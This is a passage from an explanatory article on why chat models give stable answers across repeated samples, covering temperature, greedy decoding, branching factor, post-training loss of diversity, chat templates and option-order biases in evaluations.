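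The collapse also depends on the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, but Hermes-3-8B, built from the same base model with different later training, lost 19.

Length matters because the model can depart from its most likely text at every token. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 99.9% at every step at T = 1, and a single rival has the rest. Over 200 tokens, the chance of picking the leading token every time is 99.98% at T = 0.5, 82% at T = 1 and 0.2% at T = 2. A margin that makes a one-word answer look fixed can therefore leave a long answer different in almost every run.

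Many of these departures are harmless, such as a different choice of word, but in a long task one bad token can cause a failure. Roush and colleagues' coding agents issued tens to hundreds of commands per bug, and a single malformed command could end the attempt. At T = 1, the agents fixed 33 to 37 of the 100 bugs, whichever truncation rule they used. At T = 2, agents using top-p wrote garbled commands within a few turns and fixed none. Roush and colleagues describe such failures as small sampling errors that accumulate, each taking the model further from the kind of text it was trained on.

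### Reasoning before the verdict

In the earlier example with four openings, greedy decoding always returned a verdict that sampling at T = 1 gave only 40% of the time. The same can happen when the most likely opening doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a model's reasoning can begin in one of two ways. After opening A, which has a probability of 55%, it answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. After opening B, which has a probability of 45%, it always answers "no."

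Greedy decoding picks A and then "yes" because each is the more likely option at its step. But the overall probability of "yes" at T = 1 is only 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%, so sampling gives "no" 67% of the time. An evaluator who repeated the greedy run 80 times would get "yes" every time, even though sampling at T = 1 usually gives "no."

| Setting | Opening A | "Yes" after A | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
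| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| T = 0.2 | 73.2% | 88.4% | 64.7% |
| T = 0.5 | 59.9% | 69.2% | 41.5% |
| T = 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| T = 2 | 52.5% | 55.1% | 28.9% |

The majority verdict switches from "yes" to "no" at a temperature of about 0.33. The two-answer formula can't produce this switch because it now applies to each step separately rather than to the final verdict.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls the usual method "myopic" because it adjusts each token without regard to what follows. The alternative is to raise the probability of every complete text to the power 1/T and rescale. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two methods differ. At low temperature, the usual method favors an opening whose continuations have a high total probability, even if no single one is likely, while the alternative favors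 an opening that leads to one very likely text. In the example above, the most probable complete text is opening B followed by "no," at 45%, against 33% for A followed by "yes." Greedy decoding misses it because A is more probable than B as an opening.

Lowering the temperature doesn't guarantee less variety in complete texts. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that generates two tokens, the first of which is nearly a coin flip, 51% to 49%. After the more likely first token, the second is also nearly a coin flip, but after the other it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the first token with the uncertain continuation more likely. From T = 0.2 to T = 0.1, the total entropy rises from 1.067 to 1.077 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The effect is tiny here, and the paper leaves open how much it matters in real models.

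*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) provides better evidence that greedy decoding hides answers in practice. The study forced PaLM 2, an older Google model, to start with a less likely first token and then continue greedily. With plain greedy decoding, the model often answered at once. For example, it in effect guessed when asked whether a year was even or odd. Many of the less likely first tokens led to step-by-step reasoning.

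Reasoning also makes verdicts more sensitive to temperature. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models compare pairs of chatbot replies ten times at each of several temperatures. When Qwen3-Next-80B gave only its verdict, consecutive runs agreed 98% of the time at T = 0.01 and 84% at T = 3. When it wrote a reason first, agreement between runs fell from 94% to 66%. Its agreement with human judges fell less, from 61% to 59% without a reason and from 59% to 53% with one. Part of the decline came from formatting, since 37% of its replies with reasons were unreadable at T = 3.

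### Measuring the margin directly

Suppose the evaluator's highest temperature was 2, the setting took effect, she used no truncation, and the model answers with one token. Her 20 matching answers at T = 2 are then good evidence of a large margin on this prompt. An answer with 90% probability at T = 1 would produce 20 matches at T = 2 only 0.3% of the time, assuming one rival answer. For 99% the figure is 15%, and for 99.9% it is 54%. But she cannot tell from the matches whether the probability at T = 1 is 99.9% or 99.9999%, which correspond to margins of 6.9 and 13.8. A change of wording that would change the answer at the smaller margin might not do so at the larger one.

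She could read this number directly from the token probabilities, in a single pass through the network if the answer is one token. For longer replies, Sun and Zhang read the probabilities at the *pivot token*, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. They rescale the options' probabilities to sum to 1 and average them over several runs.

They prove that at T = 1 without truncation, averaging the probabilities approaches the same value as counting the answers and never has a higher variance. Each run contributes a probability such as 0.83 instead of a 0 or 1. In the diaper experiment, estimating GPT-4o's sensitivity to price within 10% took 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with counts. Estimating it within 5% took 16 runs with probabilities and 383 with counts. With the newer GPT-5.2, the reduction was smaller, about sixfold.

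When the model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer must be averaged over runs. In the example with two openings, the probability of "yes" at the pivot is 60% in runs that begin with A and 0% in runs that begin with B. Averaging over runs gives the correct 33%, but a single greedy run would begin with A and give 60%.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much a single line of reasoning narrows a model's distribution of scores. When GPT-4o graded chatbot replies on a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of its possible scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 after it wrote one explanation. They attribute this to the model's commitment to one line of reasoning. An evaluator who reads the probabilities after one explanation will therefore tend to overestimate the margin.

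The probabilities also contain information that the top answer leaves out. Wang and colleagues found that, in 92 of 120 comparisons, the probability-weighted average of the judges' possible scores or verdicts predicted human preferences more accurately than the most likely one.

Two shortcuts are risky. Forcing the model to answer in one word puts the pivot at the start, but it can also change the probabilities being measured. When Sun and Zhang tried it, GPT-4o's choice probabilities were closer to 0% or 100% than in free-form replies. Asking the model to state its own probabilities worked even worse. GPT-4o put its chance of buying Pampers at 42 to 49% across the price range, although it almost always chose them below 30 cents.

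The margin applies only to the prompt on which it was measured. In the diaper experiment, a price difference of a few cents took GPT-4o from near-unanimity to an even split. Roush and colleagues found a similar change when they hid facts in novels and asked models to retrieve them. Under greedy decoding, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 nats in a text of 8,000 tokens to 0.37 nats in a text of a million. If there were only two possible answers, the favored answer's probability would have fallen from about 99.7% to 88%.

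## Why do chat models vary so little from one sample to the next?

Chat models often favor one answer by a large margin, for two main reasons. Some questions have only one good answer, so a model that has learned it should give it nearly all the probability. Other questions have many good answers, but training has put most of the probability on a few of them. Repeated samples look equally stable in both cases.

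A word-association test leaves room for variation because almost any related word will do, whereas a model asked for the capital of France should answer "Paris" at every temperature. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared the first associations of 100 people with those of three models, each prompted 100 times. For "beach," the people gave 30 different words, and 47% of the people said "sand." At a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B gave 17 different words, Llama-3.1-8B gave 4, and Qwen2.5-32B answered "sand" all 100 times.

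Which part of an answer should vary also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts tasks into eight categories on this basis. In a math problem with one solution, for example, the method may vary but the final answer should not. The question about car bans is closer to "beach" than to the capital of France. Informed people disagree about it, so the question itself wouldn't explain why a model always answered "yes."

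### Counting the plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how narrow a model's output is with the *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole text in nats and N is its length in tokens. For a single token, H is the sum of -p ln(p) over the possible tokens, where p is each token's probability. The branching factor is 4 if four tokens are equally likely, since H is ln(4), and 1 if one token is certain, since H is 0.

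For the earlier example with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 1, the entropy is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.83 nats, so the branching factor is about 2.3. The branching factor falls to about 1.6 at T = 0.5 and rises to about 2.8 at T = 2.

A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds, for example, to a top token with a probability of about 95.5% and one alternative with the rest. Even this allows as much variety over 100 tokens as 83 million equally likely texts (1.2 to the power of 100), though many of them may mean the same thing.

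The average branching factor also doesn't show where the choices occur. Suppose a two-token text begins with one of four equally likely tokens, and the first token fully determines the second. Its average branching factor is 2, the same as for a text with two equally likely tokens at each step. An evaluator interested in a one-word answer therefore needs the branching factor at that word. Branching factors are also comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way.

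### What post-training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Companies turn it into a chat model through *post-training*, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Later stages reinforce replies that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks including multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random strings. They drew 50 samples per prompt at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. Post-training divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. Post-training had a much larger effect than the model's size or generation, or the amount of detail in the prompt.

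The absolute numbers are probably too low. Yang and colleagues calculated entropy after applying top-p, so a step where one token has more than 90% of the probability counts as having only one option. They also note that 50 samples miss some rare continuations. The ratio between two versions of the same model is more reliable.

If few tokens are plausible, changing the sampling settings should make little difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-STEM, with 64 runs of each. The models reasoned before answering. The table shows their accuracy at three of the four settings; accuracy at the fourth (T = 0.6 without truncation) was in between.

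| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Largest relative drop | Branching factor at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 10.0% | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 19.8% | 1.31 |
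| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% | 1.35 |

At both sizes, the post-trained Llama model lost less accuracy than its base model. Yang and colleagues report that post-trained models typically lose under 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8%, slightly more than the 70B base model. Size seems to matter about as much as post-training here. With top-p left on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only 8.7% when the temperature rose to 1, so the under-10% figure would then fit all three post-trained models.

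The branching factor explains only part of the pattern. Base and post-trained models differ widely in branching factor at T = 1 but have nearly the same value at T = 0.6. The 70B base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a value of 1.31 and lost similar shares of their accuracy, as the theory predicts. But the DeepSeek model lost three times as large a share as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, despite having the lowest value in the table. Accuracy also depends on whether the less likely tokens lead to wrong answers, which the branching factor doesn't measure.

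### Narrowing as the text goes on

The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, because the text so far narrows down what is likely to come next. Yang and colleagues found this decline in base models too, even when the prompt was a random string, so post-training cannot be its only cause.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again, in both base and post-trained models. It was lower throughout in the post-trained models and fell faster after the jump.

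Unexpected news had a similar effect. In one scenario, the model controlled a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package and received a message that either the robot had reached the corridor safely or a cart was blocking the way. Messages that disrupted the plan raised the branching factor of the next step, although the effect was close to zero in some of the most heavily post-trained models. An evaluator who tests an agent only on tasks that go to plan may overestimate how predictable it will be when something goes wrong.

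Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models, even when they compared outputs cut to the same length. This is compatible with the earlier finding that reasoning can make verdicts more sensitive to temperature, since two runs can reach different verdicts even if each had few plausible continuations along the way.

### How training produces the narrowing

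Yang and colleagues suggest that narrow paths already exist in the base model and that post-training steers it onto them. An opening such as "Sure" makes the text look like an assistant's reply, which leaves fewer likely continuations. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write replies, with the smaller chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor fell quickly, though more slowly on MMLU.

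The experiment shows that a few words from a chat model can narrow a base model's output without retraining. It is weaker evidence that stylistic words are responsible, because the chat model supplied words where the base model was most uncertain, and those words didn't have to be stylistic.

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training narrows the output most, and the answer seems to vary by model. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7B OLMo-2 model by 42.3%, while preference optimization, which uses comparisons between replies, cut it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and preference optimization by 25.6%.

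In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 that began from the same base model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
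|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62% | -4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | -38% | -23% | -5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | -7% | 93% |

The Think version learned from millions of reasoning examples written by only two other models, which may explain its steep early loss of variety. The Instruct version learned from more varied examples, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the Think model, which had already lost variety.

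*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's outputs more varied, depending on the model and data. Preference data are more likely to make outputs less varied. Annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model already finds likely, even among equally correct ones, so a model that learns their preferences perfectly will also learn this bias.

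Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. To separate this from narrowing among acceptable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was narrowing among acceptable answers. The share was 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Low variety in the same model can therefore come from fewer mistakes on one task and from a learned habit on another.

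Varied wording can hide this kind of narrowing. On creative-writing prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An evaluator who saw different text in every run might wrongly conclude that the model was producing different ideas.

Answers with similar wording can also disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity in meaning by the same measure, yet its answers still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether it was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's position on car bans is stable should label the position in each answer rather than measure how similar the answers sound.

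### The dispute over open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) popularized the claim that chat models repeat themselves even on creative requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. They turned each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and was 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. The average similarity among a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

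Changing the sampling settings increased variety only a little. With min-p sampling at temperature 2, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

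*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged both the comparison and the description. Responses to unrelated requests share neither topic nor format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. A fairer comparison uses responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and describing it as a thief.

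In the original data, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found 61.2%, which is still two to three times as high. So much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, but that does not explain all of the repetition.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, labeled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Of the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

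The same labeling of 2,150 responses from the original study found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The responses therefore have one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters, but this hardly makes them more varied. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other topics may show less repetition.

Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they refer to "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot and call the comparison with random pairs "not a matched baseline."

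Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, so a human sample might favor the river too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 390 other prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from different models, and 0.657 between responses from different people.

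Comparing different models with different people is the fairest comparison, because nobody can resample a person the way they can a model. In that comparison, the models' answers were still more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. The study had only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were about four times as long. On a measure of shared character sequences, cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers. Davey and colleagues used only one set of sampling settings, so their results don't show how the gap changes with temperature.

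### Is a tendency from training the model's own?

Some of this repetition can be traced to the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A model that keeps returning to Elias may be repeating those stories. The tendency is no less real for that, because everything a model does depends on its training, including its answer to the question about France. Knowing the tendency's origin may also help predict when it will appear.

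Karouzos and colleagues found evidence that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. To test whether the reasoning format was limiting the variety of answers, they made the Think versions answer without reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the variety of final answers generally didn't recover. Both users and evaluators will therefore encounter the narrowing.

The prompt can still affect what the model concentrates on. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more responses were impossible to classify. Even the chat template, the role markers around a user's message, can make a model's output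 more repetitive.

A model can also have a stable answer that other models don't share. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models and reports that Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs, although gouda was not the most common answer among the models. Like the 80 answers about car bans, these runs are evidence about one prompt. Fable 5 may not choose gouda when it plans a meal or writes a shopping list.

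The evaluator who asked about car bans can use trivial questions as a control. She could ask her model to choose between two colors or two cheeses, in the same format and at the same temperatures. If it also gives the same answer to each of these 80 times, its 80 matching answers about car bans may reflect a general habit of settling on one option. If its trivial choices vary, the agreement on car bans is more likely to be specific to that question, although the wording or the order of the options could still be responsible.

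## How much of the stability comes from the prompt?

All 80 of the evaluator's runs used the same wording, option order and formatting, so any effect these had on one answer could recur in all the others. Her model may favor car bans or, if "yes" was listed first, it may just favor the first option.

Varying the temperature can't distinguish these two possibilities. Suppose the log-odds margin between "yes" and "no" combines a preference c for what "yes" means and a preference b for whichever option is listed first. The margin is c + b when "yes" comes first and c - b when it comes second. Sampling at temperature T divides the whole margin by T, regardless of how much of it comes from c or b. The table shows three models with the same margin of 5 when "yes" comes first.

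| Content c | Position b | "Yes" first, T = 1 | "Yes" first, T = 2 | "Yes" second, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 4.7% |

A temperature sweep with "yes" listed first would give the same results for all three models, but listing "no" first would show how they differ. The evaluator could then calculate c as half the sum of the two margins and b as half their difference. This is only a first approximation, because c and b may interact in real models.

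### The chat template

The chat template, with its role markers and special tokens, is a part of the prompt that evaluators rarely see. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how much this template narrows a model's output in *The Price of Format*. They gave five small open-weight chat models nine tasks, such as answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books, and sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

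The requests came in four formats: the model's full template, the same layout with meaningless markers in place of the template's own, the request with only plain labels such as "user" and "assistant," and the request alone.

The bare request produced more varied output than the full template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. In the other four, which involved three of the models, the template gave slightly more variety. Some differences were large. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed five-sentence stories, its score for variety of meaning was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, Yun and colleagues asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare request also produced headlines about sports, health and politics.

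In a comparison of all four formats on three models and three tasks, plain role words alone kept variety well below that of the bare request, so the special tokens can't be the whole cause. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that text resembling an assistant's reply leads a model to a narrow range of outputs.

The narrowing was already present in the first 50 tokens of replies to 128 instructions, where the entropy at each step, and so the branching factor, was lower with the template than without it. Higher temperatures increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template. The template may therefore be part of the reason results change little in a temperature sweep.

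However, these models learned to follow instructions inside a template, so a request without one is in an unfamiliar format, and some of the extra variety may come from a model that has partly stopped acting as an assistant. Yun and colleagues' own results support this. When they fine-tuned a 3B Llama model with the template and tested it without one, its score fell from 39% to 24% on grade-school math problems and from 31% to 16% on a test of following instructions.

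They also trained a second copy of the model on bare instructions, so that the bare request was its normal format. This copy did slightly better than the first on both tests, and its output was more varied than the first copy's templated output on eight of the nine tasks. The lost variety is therefore not just a result of mismatched formats. But the size of the effect depends on the task:

| Task | First copy, template | First copy, bare request | Second copy, bare request |
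|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from web searches | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Explanations for lay readers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Five-sentence stories | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On the two question-answering tasks, the second copy's answers varied even more than those of the mismatched first copy. On the stories, most of the extra variety disappeared when the prompt format matched the training format. The comparison uses two separately trained models, so it measures the effect of training with a template as well as that of having the template in the prompt.

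Asking for variety inside the template had mixed results. In a test with a small Llama model, a request to be creative raised the entropy of news topics from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 of the bare request. The same approach lowered the entropy of the model's book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

People who use a chat product always use the model through its template, so a result obtained with the template is the right one for predicting what they will see. An evaluator should therefore not dismiss a behavior because the template contributes to it. The same result is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in other formats, such as when a program has it continue a document.

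The instructions around a question can also have a large effect. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 instruction wordings with 500 questions from each of several datasets. Changing the wording typically moved the models' token scores more than changing the question did. The largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters and some dated from 2019, so the relative effects may differ in current models.

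### Reversing the options

A prompt can produce the same answer on almost every run. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu repeated 14 psychology studies with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, in place of human participants. They ran each study about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1.0 and expected the answers to vary. But in six studies, at least 99% of the answers to a central question were the same, which left too little variation to analyze.

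One question asked for the respondent's political orientation. In 1,026 of 1,030 runs, or 99.6%, the model called itself strongly conservative, and in the other four it called itself moderate. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the model answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. In both versions, it almost always chose the last option.

They reversed the order of the options for all nine uniform answers and counted six as robust, meaning that at least 90% of runs still gave the same answer.

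| Question | Usual answer | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | Strongly conservative | 99.6% | 0% |
| A kiss from a movie star or $50 | Kiss | 100% | 100% |
| A 1% chance of the kiss or of the $50 | Kiss | 100% | 54% |
| Is it permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | No | 100% | over 99% |
| Allow a supermarket to use footage of you in a commercial? | Yes | 99.7% | 92% |
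| Travel to a distant store for a discount on a cheap item? | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| The same for a discount on an expensive item? | Yes | 100% | over 99% |
| How much blame for a harmful side effect? | A lot | 100% | 94% |
| How much praise for a helpful side effect? | A lot | 99.2% | 3.5% |

Before the reversal, all nine answers looked equally stable. With about 500 to 1,000 runs per question at T = 1, this was also much stronger evidence of sampling stability than the evaluator's 80 answers. Yet the reversal affected the answers much as it had the three models in the first table. Some barely changed, one ended up close to an even split, and two almost completely reversed.

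The reversal also strengthened the case for the answers that stayed the same. For the trolley question, Park and colleagues also described the respondent in each run as a person with random demographic traits, such as age, religion and education. In all 982 runs, the model still called pushing the man impermissible. If it had been following list position or one fixed persona, these two changes to the prompt would probably have changed its answer.

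The bias favored different positions on different questions. The model chose the last option on the questions about politics and praise, but it chose a 1% chance of the kiss over a 1% chance of the money less often when the kiss was listed second instead of first. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's position bias on one question and subtract it from the answers to another.

Changing the political label also had a limited effect on later answers. The same survey asked how relevant concerns such as fairness or authority are to judging right and wrong. Runs that had answered "strongly liberal" rated these concerns somewhat more like human liberals than the "conservative" runs did, but still more like human conservatives than human liberals. The model may have had a right-leaning tendency that its stated orientation didn't reflect, or the rating scale itself may have been biased.

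### Position, label and near-ties

Reversing a lettered list moves the first option to the end and also changes its letter from "A" to another. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied position and label separately. They asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as two groups of countries, was closer to a third. Each comparison appeared in 32 versions, one for every combination of two label types, two label orders, two set orders, two wordings, and an instruction either to explain the answer or not to.

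Since each set appeared equally often under each label and in each position, an unbiased model would have chosen each label and position about half the time. With letters, GPT-4 chose the first option in 54% of cases but preferred "B" to "C" much more often. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label bias but increased the share of first-option choices to 73%.

The strongest bias came from an ordinary prompt that labeled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked which was closer. GPT-4 answered "B" 91.67% of the time. Under one prompt with symbols, Llama 3.1 chose the percent sign 99.44% of the time. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce the bias. Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for the first option from 68% to 58%.

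All these runs used a temperature of 0, which can make a small bias look total. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model Microsoft released in 2024. Phi-3-mini answered a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options "heat," "light," "solar" and "electrical" in four different orders. It chose "A" every time, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orders, though, "heat" had 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability on the options, and "A" had the rest.

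Greedy decoding turned this modest preference for "A" into the same wrong letter in all three orders. At T = 1, the model would often have chosen "heat," and the evaluator would have noticed a problem. If content and position both contribute to the margin, order should matter most when options are nearly tied. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) confirms this with a measure of certainty that doesn't depend on order, because each option is judged separately instead of in a list. The less certain the model was by this measure, the more often shuffling the list changed its answer. Order mostly decided among the few options the model already ranked highest.

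A model's answers can also be nearly certain and still depend on the labels. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, read the probabilities of yes-or-no answers to pairs of questions from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs, but swapping the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" changed several verdicts of the QQ equality test. Kang recommends balancing the labels and checking whether the probabilities are spread out at all before treating them as a distribution of opinions.

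People are sensitive to order too, but usually much less so. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. The poll changed the order of questions rather than answer options, so the comparison is loose, but a seven-point shift is much smaller than the reversal that Park and colleagues saw.

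### Option order in current models

Leading models now rarely choose an answer because of its position when a question has a clear right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test. GPT-5 answered 98.8% correctly in the original order and 98.7% in the shuffled order. Only five questions changed between right and wrong. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost as steady.

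Smaller models changed their answers on 25 to 30% of the questions when the options were shuffled. About as many answers became right as became wrong, which the paper interprets as randomness rather than position bias. But a model that always chose the first option would show the same balance, because shuffling would move the correct answer into first place about as often as out of it. Counting how often a model chooses each position would be a better test for position bias.

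The results are more mixed for questions of judgment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomized the order of the options in every run and counted how often GPT, Claude and Gemini models chose each position. On two-option questions about arms control, GPT chose the second option in 61.8% of about 6,700 runs, Claude in 54.7% and Gemini in 49.9%. On another set of two-option questions, none of the three had a measurable position bias. On five-option questions about military escalation, every position received 18% to 22% of the choices, close to the 20% expected without a bias.

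GPT's 61.8% rate of choosing the second option could come from a slight preference for that position on every question. It could also come from always choosing the second option on about 24% of the questions and ignoring position on the rest. In that case, an evaluator who tested one of the affected questions in a fixed order would get a perfectly stable answer that depended entirely on the order.

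*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) is the most direct test of recent models that combines resampling with reversal. It ran each question 21 times with the answers in one order and 12 times in the other. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, and listing an answer first raised how often it was chosen by only 2.1 percentage points on average. The order was therefore not responsible for the stability on most of these questions.

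There were exceptions to this average. In a later part of the study, where models answered follow-up questions, most of the order effects came from GPT-5 mini. It leaned toward the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open-ended answer, but toward the last option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Even within one model, the direction of the bias depended on the form of the question.

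Even a small effect of option order can change whether a model passes a test. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied only the order of the answer options in a test of social bias, keeping the model's weights, the decoding and the questions fixed. The model chose "unknown" in 92.6% of cases when that option came first and in about 95% when it came second or third. If the pass mark were 94%, the model would fail when "unknown" came first and pass otherwise.

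### Rating scales

Many tests of values and personality ask for a number on a scale, such as 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) used such scales in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* to separate two properties that evaluators often confuse. They call a model consistent if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and robust if its answers stay the same when the prompt changes. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey and ran every version of each question 25 times.

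Reversing the order of the answer options left the distribution of answers exactly unchanged on 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B, 8% for Llama-3.1-8B and none for Llama-3.2-1B. The smaller models' answers also varied more between identical runs, which makes an exact match harder for them, so the direction of the change is more informative. All nine models chose the same option more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

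The problem also affected larger models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models 180 survey questions, three times each, at a temperature of 0. They reversed the direction of the scale and varied whether the model answered with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. The way the scale was presented could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model resembles one country more than another.

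*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found an even larger shift of about 0.20 on such a scale, again toward the later options. Summary measures can hide such shifts. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options affected the models' responses, but the main summary rate changed only from 0.570 to 0.584.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

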